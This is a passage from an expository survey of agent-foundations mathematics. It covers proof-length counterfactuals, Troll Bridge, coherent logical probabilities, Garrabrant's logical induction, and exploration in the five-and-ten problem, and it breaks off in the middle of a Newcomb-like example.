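At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant proposed an informal test for this, which the participants nicknamed the "Trolljecture". Suppose the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B". According to the conjecture, B is then a genuine consequence of supposing A, even if A is impossible. There is no agreed definition of a genuine consequence, so a counterexample has to be a case where the test's answer seems clearly wrong.

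Sam Eisenstat found one and presented it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. An agent chooses between two actions with these payoffs:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise it takes action 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, it seems clear that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. Yet PA proves that it would get 0. The proof can go as follows:

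1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. It must then get 10, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. PA can verify that it has this proof, and can therefore prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But the agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.
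5. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

If PA is consistent, it has no proof that the agent would get anything other than 0 from action 1. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The agent in fact takes action 2 and gets 5.

The conjecture was arguably meant to compare two proofs, and here only one exists, so Eisenstat also gives a version in which both do. In this version, the agent looks only at proofs up to length *n*. PA can now prove that action 1 yields 10. The proof traces the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2, so the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is true because its "if" clause is false. This proof must be longer than *n*, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is much shorter, since its length grows only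 with the logarithm of *n*, so the conjecture still selects the wrong answer.

Eisenstat attributes the problem to reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. The agent's search causes it to act, but step 2 derives the search's success from the action. The inference is valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. Pearl's intervention avoids such inferences by cutting the links between a variable and its causes. Eisenstat concludes that logical facts have no good equivalent yet.

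*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding premises. It assumes that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These premises contradict each other, but one can still ask which conclusions have the shortest proofs. A proof that the agent gets 10 takes a few steps, because the payoff follows directly from the premises. A proof that it doesn't get 10 is longer because it has to go through Gödel's theorem, so the test now gives the intuitive answer.

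The revised test also fits the way mathematicians can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The theorem's proof is presumably very long, so deriving a contradiction from its negation takes many steps, while many other conclusions take only a few. But the test does not explain why, before Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently about sets from axioms that quickly lead to a contradiction. Eisenstat later found a counterexample to the revised version too. *Counterfactual Induction* returns to the idea and builds a generalised kind of probability on the lengths of proofs.

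### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's example is the core of a problem that Demski retells as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely, −10 if the bridge explodes, and 0 if it wades through the stream.

In the pure proof version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs about what each action yields and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it can prove nothing useful, it stays off the bridge. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

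1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given how the agent works, PA must have proved that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this, PA proves that crossing yields 10, because the "if" clause is false. The agent crosses whenever it has such a proof, and PA can verify this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
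5. PA has proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Therefore, if PA proves C, then C is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent can also prove that not crossing yields 0, so it doesn't cross. Demski first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general. Making the two assumptions in the order above avoids the problem.

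Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. PA is presumably consistent, in which case the bridge would hold, but the agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by stepping onto the bridge. He does not object to the agent's refusal to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove that PA is consistent to prove the bridge safe, and it could never do that.

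Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In the original case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent reasoning would cause the agent to cross and the troll to destroy the bridge. The agent stays off because crossing would be evidence that its reasoning is inconsistent. An agent that chooses by proof adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, much as an evidential agent conditions on an act.

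The reader who spotted this gap in the use of Löb's theorem had first suspected that the result depends on the agent's default action. If the agent crosses when it can prove nothing, the argument fails. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control arithmetic, but it still concludes by a circular argument that crossing would be a disaster.

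### An agent that can weigh the risk

The agent might seem to refuse only because it requires certainty. If it could assign probabilities, it could treat an inconsistency in its logic as a small risk and cross anyway. If the probability of an explosion is *p*, the expected value of crossing is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*, so the agent should cross if *p* is below 50%.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent's probabilities respect logic, so it gives probability zero to anything that its logic refutes. It follows three rules:

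- If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
- If it gives not crossing probability zero, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. They ensure that the agent never has to condition on an action with probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the first rule. With C as before, the agent can reason:

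1. Suppose that C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either crossing had the higher expected utility, or the agent gave crossing probability zero.
3. Crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. Since C is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, and it expects 0 from not crossing.
4. So the agent gave crossing probability zero and crossed because of the first rule. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
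5. Therefore, if C is provable, then C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross. The size of the loss doesn't matter as long as crossing is worth less than 0. If an explosion were worth −0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than about 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski's agent would still refuse, because it has proved that the explosion would happen.

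According to Demski, the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, which doesn't require logical omniscience. A reader objected that Löb's theorem, as usually stated, is about everything PA can prove, while a real agent can search only finitely many proofs. Demski replied that a version of the theorem holds for bounded searches, though it needs further assumptions to ensure that the agent finds the right proof.

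It doesn't help either if the agent faces the same bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens. Crossing at random is also a "dumb reason", so the troll blows up the bridge in those rounds. If the agent has a proof that crossing is bad, it can cross only at random or because of the chicken rule, and both lead to an explosion. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad.

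Demski sees random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. An agent can be designed to take any action it has proved it won't take, any action it gives probability zero, or any action it gives a probability below some small threshold. It can also take each action at random with a small probability. All these methods keep the agent from being too sure of what it will do, and the troll can punish an agent for using any of them.

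He claims that the result also holds for an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores, though he omits the proof. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. This failure would be particularly strange because the agent would never have had a bad experience of crossing.

A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, can escape this trap if it starts out expecting crossing to go well. It then crosses deliberately and keeps getting 10. If it crosses only when exploring, it sees the bridge explode every time and may never learn to cross. The logical agents, by contrast, become certain of disaster whatever they believed at first.

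### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes it vulnerable to the troll. Dropping the rule would be worse, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. To do without it, the agent would need another way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of counterpossibles. Demski also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

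Several readers denied that there was anything to fix. One gave a sane-sounding version of the agent's reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent, which means I am inconsistent and the bridge will explode. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously pathological. Defenders of choosing by proof have also told him that it makes sense for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent. He considers that claim the crux of the dispute, because if it is right, the problem does not count against their theory.

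He answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore play something else. This is a bad way to evaluate a move, because she should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it would be foolish.

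After further discussion, he conceded part of the point. Players can reasonably expect more mistakes from themselves after a move that already looks foolish for some other reason. An agent that acts only on proofs may have such a reason, because it knows it would never take an unproved risk unless something had gone wrong. An agent that uses probabilities lacks this reason. It could cross as a calculated risk, so crossing would be a sign of madness only if it had already proved that crossing was bad. The reply that refusing is sane is therefore much stronger for the agent that acts only on proofs.

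Another reader distinguished predicting the agent from being the agent. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But an agent that is still deciding should consider only what crossing would bring about. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with every line of the proof and still say that the agent should cross.

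Another suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the proof. People presumably do something like this, but Demski replied that a theory has to specify when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, yet its beliefs need time to become reasonable. An agent that stops too soon may also wrongly decide that a useful line of thought is dangerous and never discover the mistake.

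Demski concludes that an agent can cross only if its expectations about its options are allowed to differ from what it can prove about them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he recalls that Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for a broadly causal theory, in which the agent intervenes on its action using either physical or logical causation. An FDT agent would cross if its graph had no arrow from its own node to the consistency of arithmetic, because setting the node to "cross" would then not change whether arithmetic is consistent. But someone would have to draw that graph, and proof search was supposed to make this unnecessary.

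## Giving probabilities to mathematical statements

Even with a correct graph, an FDT agent needs probabilities for the outputs of functions she has not finished computing. Equation (4) does not specify where she gets them, and Demski assumes that his agent at the bridge has probabilities that respect logic. No computer can meet one obvious standard, which is that the probabilities obey the usual rules and give every theorem probability 1. An agent who did meet it couldn't condition on the actions she doesn't take.

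### What coherence requires

The logician Haim Gaifman made the standard precise in 1964. Let P give every sentence of arithmetic a number from 0 to 1. P is *coherent* with respect to Peano arithmetic (PA) if it meets three conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

A coherent P amounts to a probability distribution over the consistent ways of answering every question that PA leaves open. P can therefore assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. It must assign 0 or 1 to any sentence about what a halting program returns, because tracing the program's run gives a proof or refutation of that sentence in PA.

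Suppose an agent's decision function halts and returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem. Peano arithmetic proves that the output is "one box" and not "both", so coherence requires her to give "one box" probability 1 and "both" probability 0. If she evaluates two-boxing by conditioning on it, she gets 0/0, as with any act of probability zero. This blocks the evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote. More computing power would not help, because the problem arises for an agent who has already finished the calculation.

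An agent who has not finished can still give "both" a positive probability and condition on it. But her probabilities are then incoherent, and the usual rules no longer determine what the result should be.

No program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic in any case. Suppose that one could. Another program could then use it as follows:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in order, and start with a theorem such as 0 = 0, which has probability 1.
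2. Take the next sentence on the list, φ. Let ψ be the conjunction of everything chosen so far, which has positive probability.
3. "ψ and φ" and "ψ and not φ" exclude each other, and one of them holds whenever ψ does. Their probabilities therefore add up to P(ψ), so at least one of them is positive. Choose φ or its negation accordingly, and return to step 2. (If the program for P gives only closer and closer approximations, work on both until one is clearly above zero.)

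The chosen sentences form a theory that contains every arithmetic sentence or its negation. The theory is consistent, because a contradiction among the chosen sentences would give their conjunction probability 0. It includes every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. A program can check whether any given sentence belongs to it by working down the list. But no such theory exists. Gödel proved this in 1931 under an assumption stronger than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser proved it in 1936 assuming only consistency. So no program computes P, even with unlimited time for each question.

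Computability conflicts with giving theorems probability 1. A program can easily obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, it could give every sentence without these connectives a probability of 50%, treat them as independent, and calculate the rest with truth tables. But it would then give 50% to the theorem that 6288 + 1048 = 7336.

The proof rules out a program that computes coherent probabilities, but it doesn't rule out one that outputs guesses that get closer and closer to coherent probabilities without ever indicating how close they are.

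### Which demand to give up

Before logical induction, several philosophers and computer scientists had proposed weaker or different standards. In 1983, Daniel Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's equations, and when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, this counted strongly in favour of his theory. But a logically omniscient reasoner would already have been certain of the orbit and of what the theory implied about it, so she would have learned nothing from Einstein's derivation.

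Garber added sentences of the form "T implies E", where T is a theory and E is an observation, to the agent's language. He treated them as unanalysed units and let the agent be uncertain about them. She must still be certain of anything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and she must accept that if T is true and T implies E, then E is true. Garber gave up the demand that every logical truth have probability 1. His proposal lets an agent learn that T implies E, but it doesn't determine how probable she should consider that implication before she learns it.

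Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 and dropped the requirement that probabilities be coherent across the whole language. His agent considers only a finite collection of sentences relevant to her problem. Her probabilities have to be coherent within that collection, given the implications she can establish with limited resources. She can therefore assign a probability of 10% to a remote digit of pi being a 7. She may have to revise her probabilities if she enlarges the collection or calculates further.

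In 2012, Demski described a way to assign probabilities to sentences by building a theory at random. The process draws sentences one after another, with simpler ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. No program can always recognise an inconsistency, but a program can keep a sentence provisionally and drop it if a contradiction turns up, so its estimates can converge to coherent probabilities. Demski did not require the estimates to be coherent at finite stages. The method of Garrabrant and colleagues also becomes coherent only in the limit, but they say its main appeal is that its probabilities become reasonable much sooner.

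Marcus Hutter and three co-authors (2013) kept coherence and added further requirements, including that an agent should not be certain of anything logic leaves open and that she should learn general claims from examples. As she sees more numbers with some property, and eventually all of them, her probability that every number has it should approach 1. Hutter and his co-authors showed that probabilities with these features exist, but gave up computability. Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can even approximate such probabilities.

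Any successor therefore has to give up at least one of three properties: a program can approximate its probabilities, they become coherent in the limit, and it learns every general claim from that claim's instances. Logical induction gives up the third.

### Prices that limited traders cannot exploit

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used it to support the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and an agent will buy or sell such shares at a price equal to her probability for the sentence. If she gives both φ and its negation a probability of 0.6, someone can sell her a share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so he pays her $1 and keeps $0.20, whichever it is.

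If she priced both at $0.40 instead, he could buy both for $0.80 and collect $1. He doesn't need to know whether φ is true, or even what it means. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

This betting argument is too demanding for an agent with limited time. Suppose she assigns a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7, and a bookmaker has already computed the digit. He can buy or sell a bet on the digit at her price, whichever is sure to win. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, only a logically omniscient agent is safe from such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bettors' computing power, and they count the agent's prices as faulty only if a bettor could make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

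The setting has three parts. The first is a *deductive process*, which outputs theorems over time and never retracts them. D*n* is the finite set of theorems it has output by day *n*. For example, D*n* could contain every theorem that PA can prove in at most *n* characters.

A *market* gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1 each day, and these prices are the agent's probabilities for that day. They represent what she believes that day, which may differ from what she could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones if there were fifteen or twenty.

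A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. The trader must produce its strategy for day *n* in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in its orders.

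In one permitted strategy, a trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which mean the same thing, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares traded of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 70 cents, the trader buys 0.2 shares of φ for 10 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 14 cents. The two holdings cancel out, so the trader gains 4 cents.

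Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on day *n* by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits D*n* and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the holdings a plausible value. A trader *exploits* the market if the plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share each day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader's worst plausible value falls by 50 cents a day. From then on, every share it holds is certainly worth $1, and each new purchase earns it 50 cents. Its possible losses stop growing while its gains continue forever, so it exploits the market.

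Traders can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is in D*n*, every permitted labelling makes at least one of φ and ψ true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits. A trader may make money from it, but none can win unlimited amounts while keeping its own possible losses limited.

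### How the algorithm sets prices

It is not obvious that a logical inductor exists, because the prices must depend on the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other would therefore profit at every price. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, because a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents must do neither at some price in between.

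Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to find suitable prices for a single trader. If the trader deals in *k* sentences on a given day, the prices of those sentences form a point in a *k*-dimensional cube. They adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous and keeps every point inside the cube, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved.

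When the market prices only one sentence and a trader buys 0.7 − *p* shares at price *p*, the adjusted price is *p* + (0.7 − *p*) = 0.7. The trader buys nothing at 0.7, so the price stays there. If a trader instead buys one share at any price, the adjustment raises the price to 1 and the cutoff keeps it there.

At a fixed point, the trader either makes no trade in a sentence, buys shares in it for $1 each, or sells them for nothing. A share pays at most $1, and selling one for nothing brings in no money, so the trader can't profit from any of these trades. The exact fixed-point prices may not be expressible as fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that limit the trader's gain on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and at most $1 over all days.

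There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, each of which defines a trader. If a trader's program doesn't produce a valid strategy within its time limit, that trader makes no trade that day. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*, so only finitely many are active on any given day.

The algorithm also runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget, and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could lose more than that budget. It gives trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. The sum of *b* × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ over all traders and budgets is 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.

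If any trader exploited the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would too. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's investments and can lose at most $2 on its other investments, so it would also exploit the market. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the combined trader's total gain below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

### What the prices are guaranteed to do

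The criterion is only about trading, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from it. In most of the proofs, they describe a trader who would exploit any market that lacked the property being proved.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a profit. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices satisfy Gaifman's other conditions. A program can compute the prices for each day, although no program can compute their limits.

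A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it has the proofs. Suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but the runs get longer so quickly that the proof for the *n*th input appears long after day *n*. The claims about individual inputs are easy to write down, and each is a theorem. For any such sequence, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however late its proof arrives. Otherwise a trader could keep making a profit by buying these theorems one at a time for less than 1 and waiting for each proof.

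Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before checking it.

Market prices also come to reflect which sentences exclude each other. On day *n*, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for the *n*th input add up to almost 1, even if none is yet priced above the others. If the sum stayed well above 1, a trader could profit by selling a share of each, just as it could by selling φ and its negation at 60 cents each, though here it may have to wait for a proof before the profit is secure.

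If the market finds no useful pattern, it sets prices by frequency. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict certain remote digits of pi, the market learns to price each claim that such a digit is a 7 at about 10 cents. This matches intuition, although coherence would require a price of $0 or $1. When the deductive process later reaches a particular digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

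The prices are well calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in a sequence that the market prices at about 80% when it reaches them, the proportion that are true settles at about 80%, if it settles at all. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are all true if some unpredictable digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is 50%. Yet at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences could be true, and the next 10,000 could all be false. The market's prices would then look badly calibrated even though they were reasonable.

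An FDT agent needs beliefs about a procedure that uses those same beliefs, so it matters that a logical inductor can handle sentences about its own prices. Suppose there is one sentence for each day *n*, "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents". As *n* grows, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

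A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If PA is consistent, one such sentence is the statement that PA is consistent. For any quickly generated series of particular computations, the market learns that none of them will output a contradiction from PA's axioms, but it never becomes certain of the general claim that no computation will. Hutter and his co-authors demanded that learning from instances lead to certainty in the general claim, and logical induction does not meet that demand.

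### What the guarantees leave open

These results describe what happens eventually. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor, so someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still meet the criterion. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem once, on a particular day, therefore has no guarantee that her probabilities that day are sensible. The theorems are more useful to an agent who faces a long series of similar problems.

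There is also no general way to calculate how long she must wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below some threshold after the day named for it. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. This test would decide which sentences PA can prove, and no program can do that.

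The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but it resembles many practical methods that combine several predictors. They suggest testing a similar approach in a narrow field of reasoning, with simple traders and approximate prices. Whether that would work well was an open question when they wrote.

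Another difficulty is that more than one set of probabilities can satisfy the criterion. The algorithm's prices depend on the order in which it lists the traders, because earlier traders have more weight. One could also admit only traders whose running time grows in proportion to *n*, which would make the market need less computation but be worse at finding patterns. Two agents could therefore satisfy the criterion with different logical inductors and disagree about what the same function is likely to return. They will eventually agree if PA settles the answer, but they may have to act before then.

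It can also be hard to see why a price changed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that the way their market updates probabilities is "not very transparent". They allow that there could be a more principled account of how a single new proof should affect related probabilities.

### From probabilities to decisions

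Logical induction does not tell an agent what to do, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, or what to think about. An agent whose decision depends on Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about primes, would want to concentrate on relevant facts, but the algorithm has no obvious way to do this. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an agent that consults a partly trained logical inductor to see which facts are related, and sometimes decides to train it further, but they describe this as speculative. They are more confident that logical inductors can replace omniscient reasoners in theoretical models, such as those in game theory and economics.

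*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses the game-theoretic use through a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA proved that two FairBots both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. This implication is itself provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that they cooperate. If PA proves only truths about the programs, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

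FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and a program with a limited search may find no such proof about an unfamiliar opponent. Levine points out that an agent like this may need a degree of confidence instead. A logical inductor can provide one by assigning a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates." It can revise that probability as related theorems are proved, even if it is still far from a proof that would settle the question.

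But an agent playing against her twin needs a probability that the twin cooperates for each possible output of her own function. A logical inductor gives conditional probabilities as the ratio of two prices. If the condition is consistent with PA, these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for PA with that condition as an extra axiom, so they have all the usual guarantees.

This covers supposing that PA is consistent or that it is inconsistent, since PA proves neither. It doesn't cover the supposition FDT needs, that a halting function returns a value other than its actual output, because PA refutes that supposition.

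Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves lacking a property called modularity. By the end of 1994 there was a proof of the theorem, so in classical logic its falsity implied everything, including that 1 = 2. Similarly, a logical inductor can give a false sentence a positive probability until the deductive process rules it out, and an agent can condition on the sentence during that time. Garrabrant and colleagues think the resulting answers are likely to be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time, but they can't guarantee it. In the limit, the false sentence has probability zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0 again.

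## Choosing by conditional expectation under logical uncertainty

An agent has to decide before her function's output has been proved. At that stage, a logical inductor will normally still assign every possible output a positive price. She could therefore calculate her expected utility conditional on each output and choose the output with the highest. This is the evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote, and it needs neither a dependency graph nor a theory of counterpossibles. But it works only if the inductor's conditional prices are sensible for outputs that the agent never produces.

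### Five and ten with a logical inductor

Suppose an agent program consults a logical inductor each day and returns either 5 or 10. Its utility is 0.5 if it returns 5 and 1 if it returns 10. The agent returns 5 if its expected utility given 5 is higher than its expected utility given 10, and otherwise it returns 10. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up returning 5 forever, although it should learn to return 10.

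The reason is that a conditional price is in effect the price of a bet that the market cancels if the condition turns out false. Traders can build such a bet from ordinary shares. To bet on A given B at 40 cents, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.4 shares of B. If B is true, the trader gains 60 cents when A is true and loses 40 cents when it is false. If B is false, all the shares are worthless, and the trader breaks even because the share of "A and B" cost as much as the sale of B brought in.

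Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It spends this money on conditional bets that keep the expected utility given 5 near 0.5 and given 10 near 0. The agent compares the two and returns 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about 10 were wrong, but they are void because the agent did not return 10. The trader keeps its money and does the same the next day. Other traders may bet correctly that 10 is worth 1, but they have too little money to move the price, and they earn nothing from correct bets about an action the agent never takes.

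This market is still a logical inductor, because no trader makes unlimited profits from it. The example assumes that the deductive process settles each day's result by the following day. If settling takes longer, the rich trader can space its bets further apart.

Like a spurious proof, the low price for 10 persists only because the agent acts on it. Theorists use the rich trader as a worst case because the ordinary behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. The example shows that the failure is possible under the definition of a logical inductor, but not how often it would occur.

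Eisenstat repairs this example by requiring each day's prices to respect "and", "or" and "not", and to give probability 1 to everything that already has a proof. It is easy to prove that if the agent returns 10, its utility is 1. As long as "the agent returns 10" has a positive price, the expected utility given 10 must then be exactly 1, whatever the rich trader does. But an agent with such proofs could have chosen by proof in the first place, and the repair doesn't help when the agent has to generalise from experience.

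Adding traders who bet that the agent might return 10 would not be enough. They could keep the probability of 10 above some minimum, but the rich trader loses money only on days when the agent actually returns 10.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries to avoid using conditional bets. (A Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor.) Traders receive a possible action as an input, and the market runs separately for each action, so the agent has separate beliefs about what each action would lead to. The scheme scores traders on their predictions for the action the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals too. That seems right, because a trader can predict anything about an action the agent avoids without hurting its score.

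### Exploration and its price

The agent can correct the false price by sometimes taking the action that looks worse. One way to arrange this is to choose a small threshold, such as 1%, and give the agent three rules:

- If the market gives "the agent returns 5" a probability below 1%, the agent returns 5.
- If the market gives "the agent returns 10" a probability below 1%, the agent returns 10.
- Otherwise, the agent compares the two conditional expectations as before.

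This is a chicken rule with a threshold. It produces *exploration*, in which the agent tries actions it does not expect to be best, without requiring randomness. Suppose the agent usually returns 10. If the probability of 5 were predictably below 1%, the agent would predictably return 5, and traders would profit by buying shares in that outcome. The price therefore settles very close to 1%, just as the price of the sentence that is true only if it costs less than 80 cents settles very close to 80 cents. The agent returns 5 on about 1% of days, and traders can't predict which days those will be.

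The rich trader can no longer win, because the agent still returns 10 on some days even if the trader makes 10 look worthless. On those days the agent gets a utility of 1 and the trader loses its bets. In the long run, the agent returns 10 on about 99% of days, for an average utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

Exploration does very little harm here because the worse action is still fairly good. But if one option is a button that destroys the world, an agent that presses it with 1% probability at each decision has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 decisions, and will almost certainly press it eventually.

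In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent can avoid pressing the button, but it can also avoid a good action that it wrongly believes is dangerous. Demski expects that proving the agent learns well will require restrictive conditions, such as the agent knowing that no action leads to catastrophe.

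### A predictor who knows no more than the agent

An agent that explores may take an action because it calculated that the action is best or because a rule forced it to explore. A predictor may find actions taken for one of these reasons much harder to foresee than actions taken for the other, and this matters a great deal in problems like Newcomb's.

Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent will return 5 today, and change the agent's utility to

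(action + 100*p*) / 1000

The agent gets slightly more for returning 10 and much more if the market expected it to return 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the role of taking both boxes, except that the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. The payoffs are as follows when the market is nearly sure of either action:

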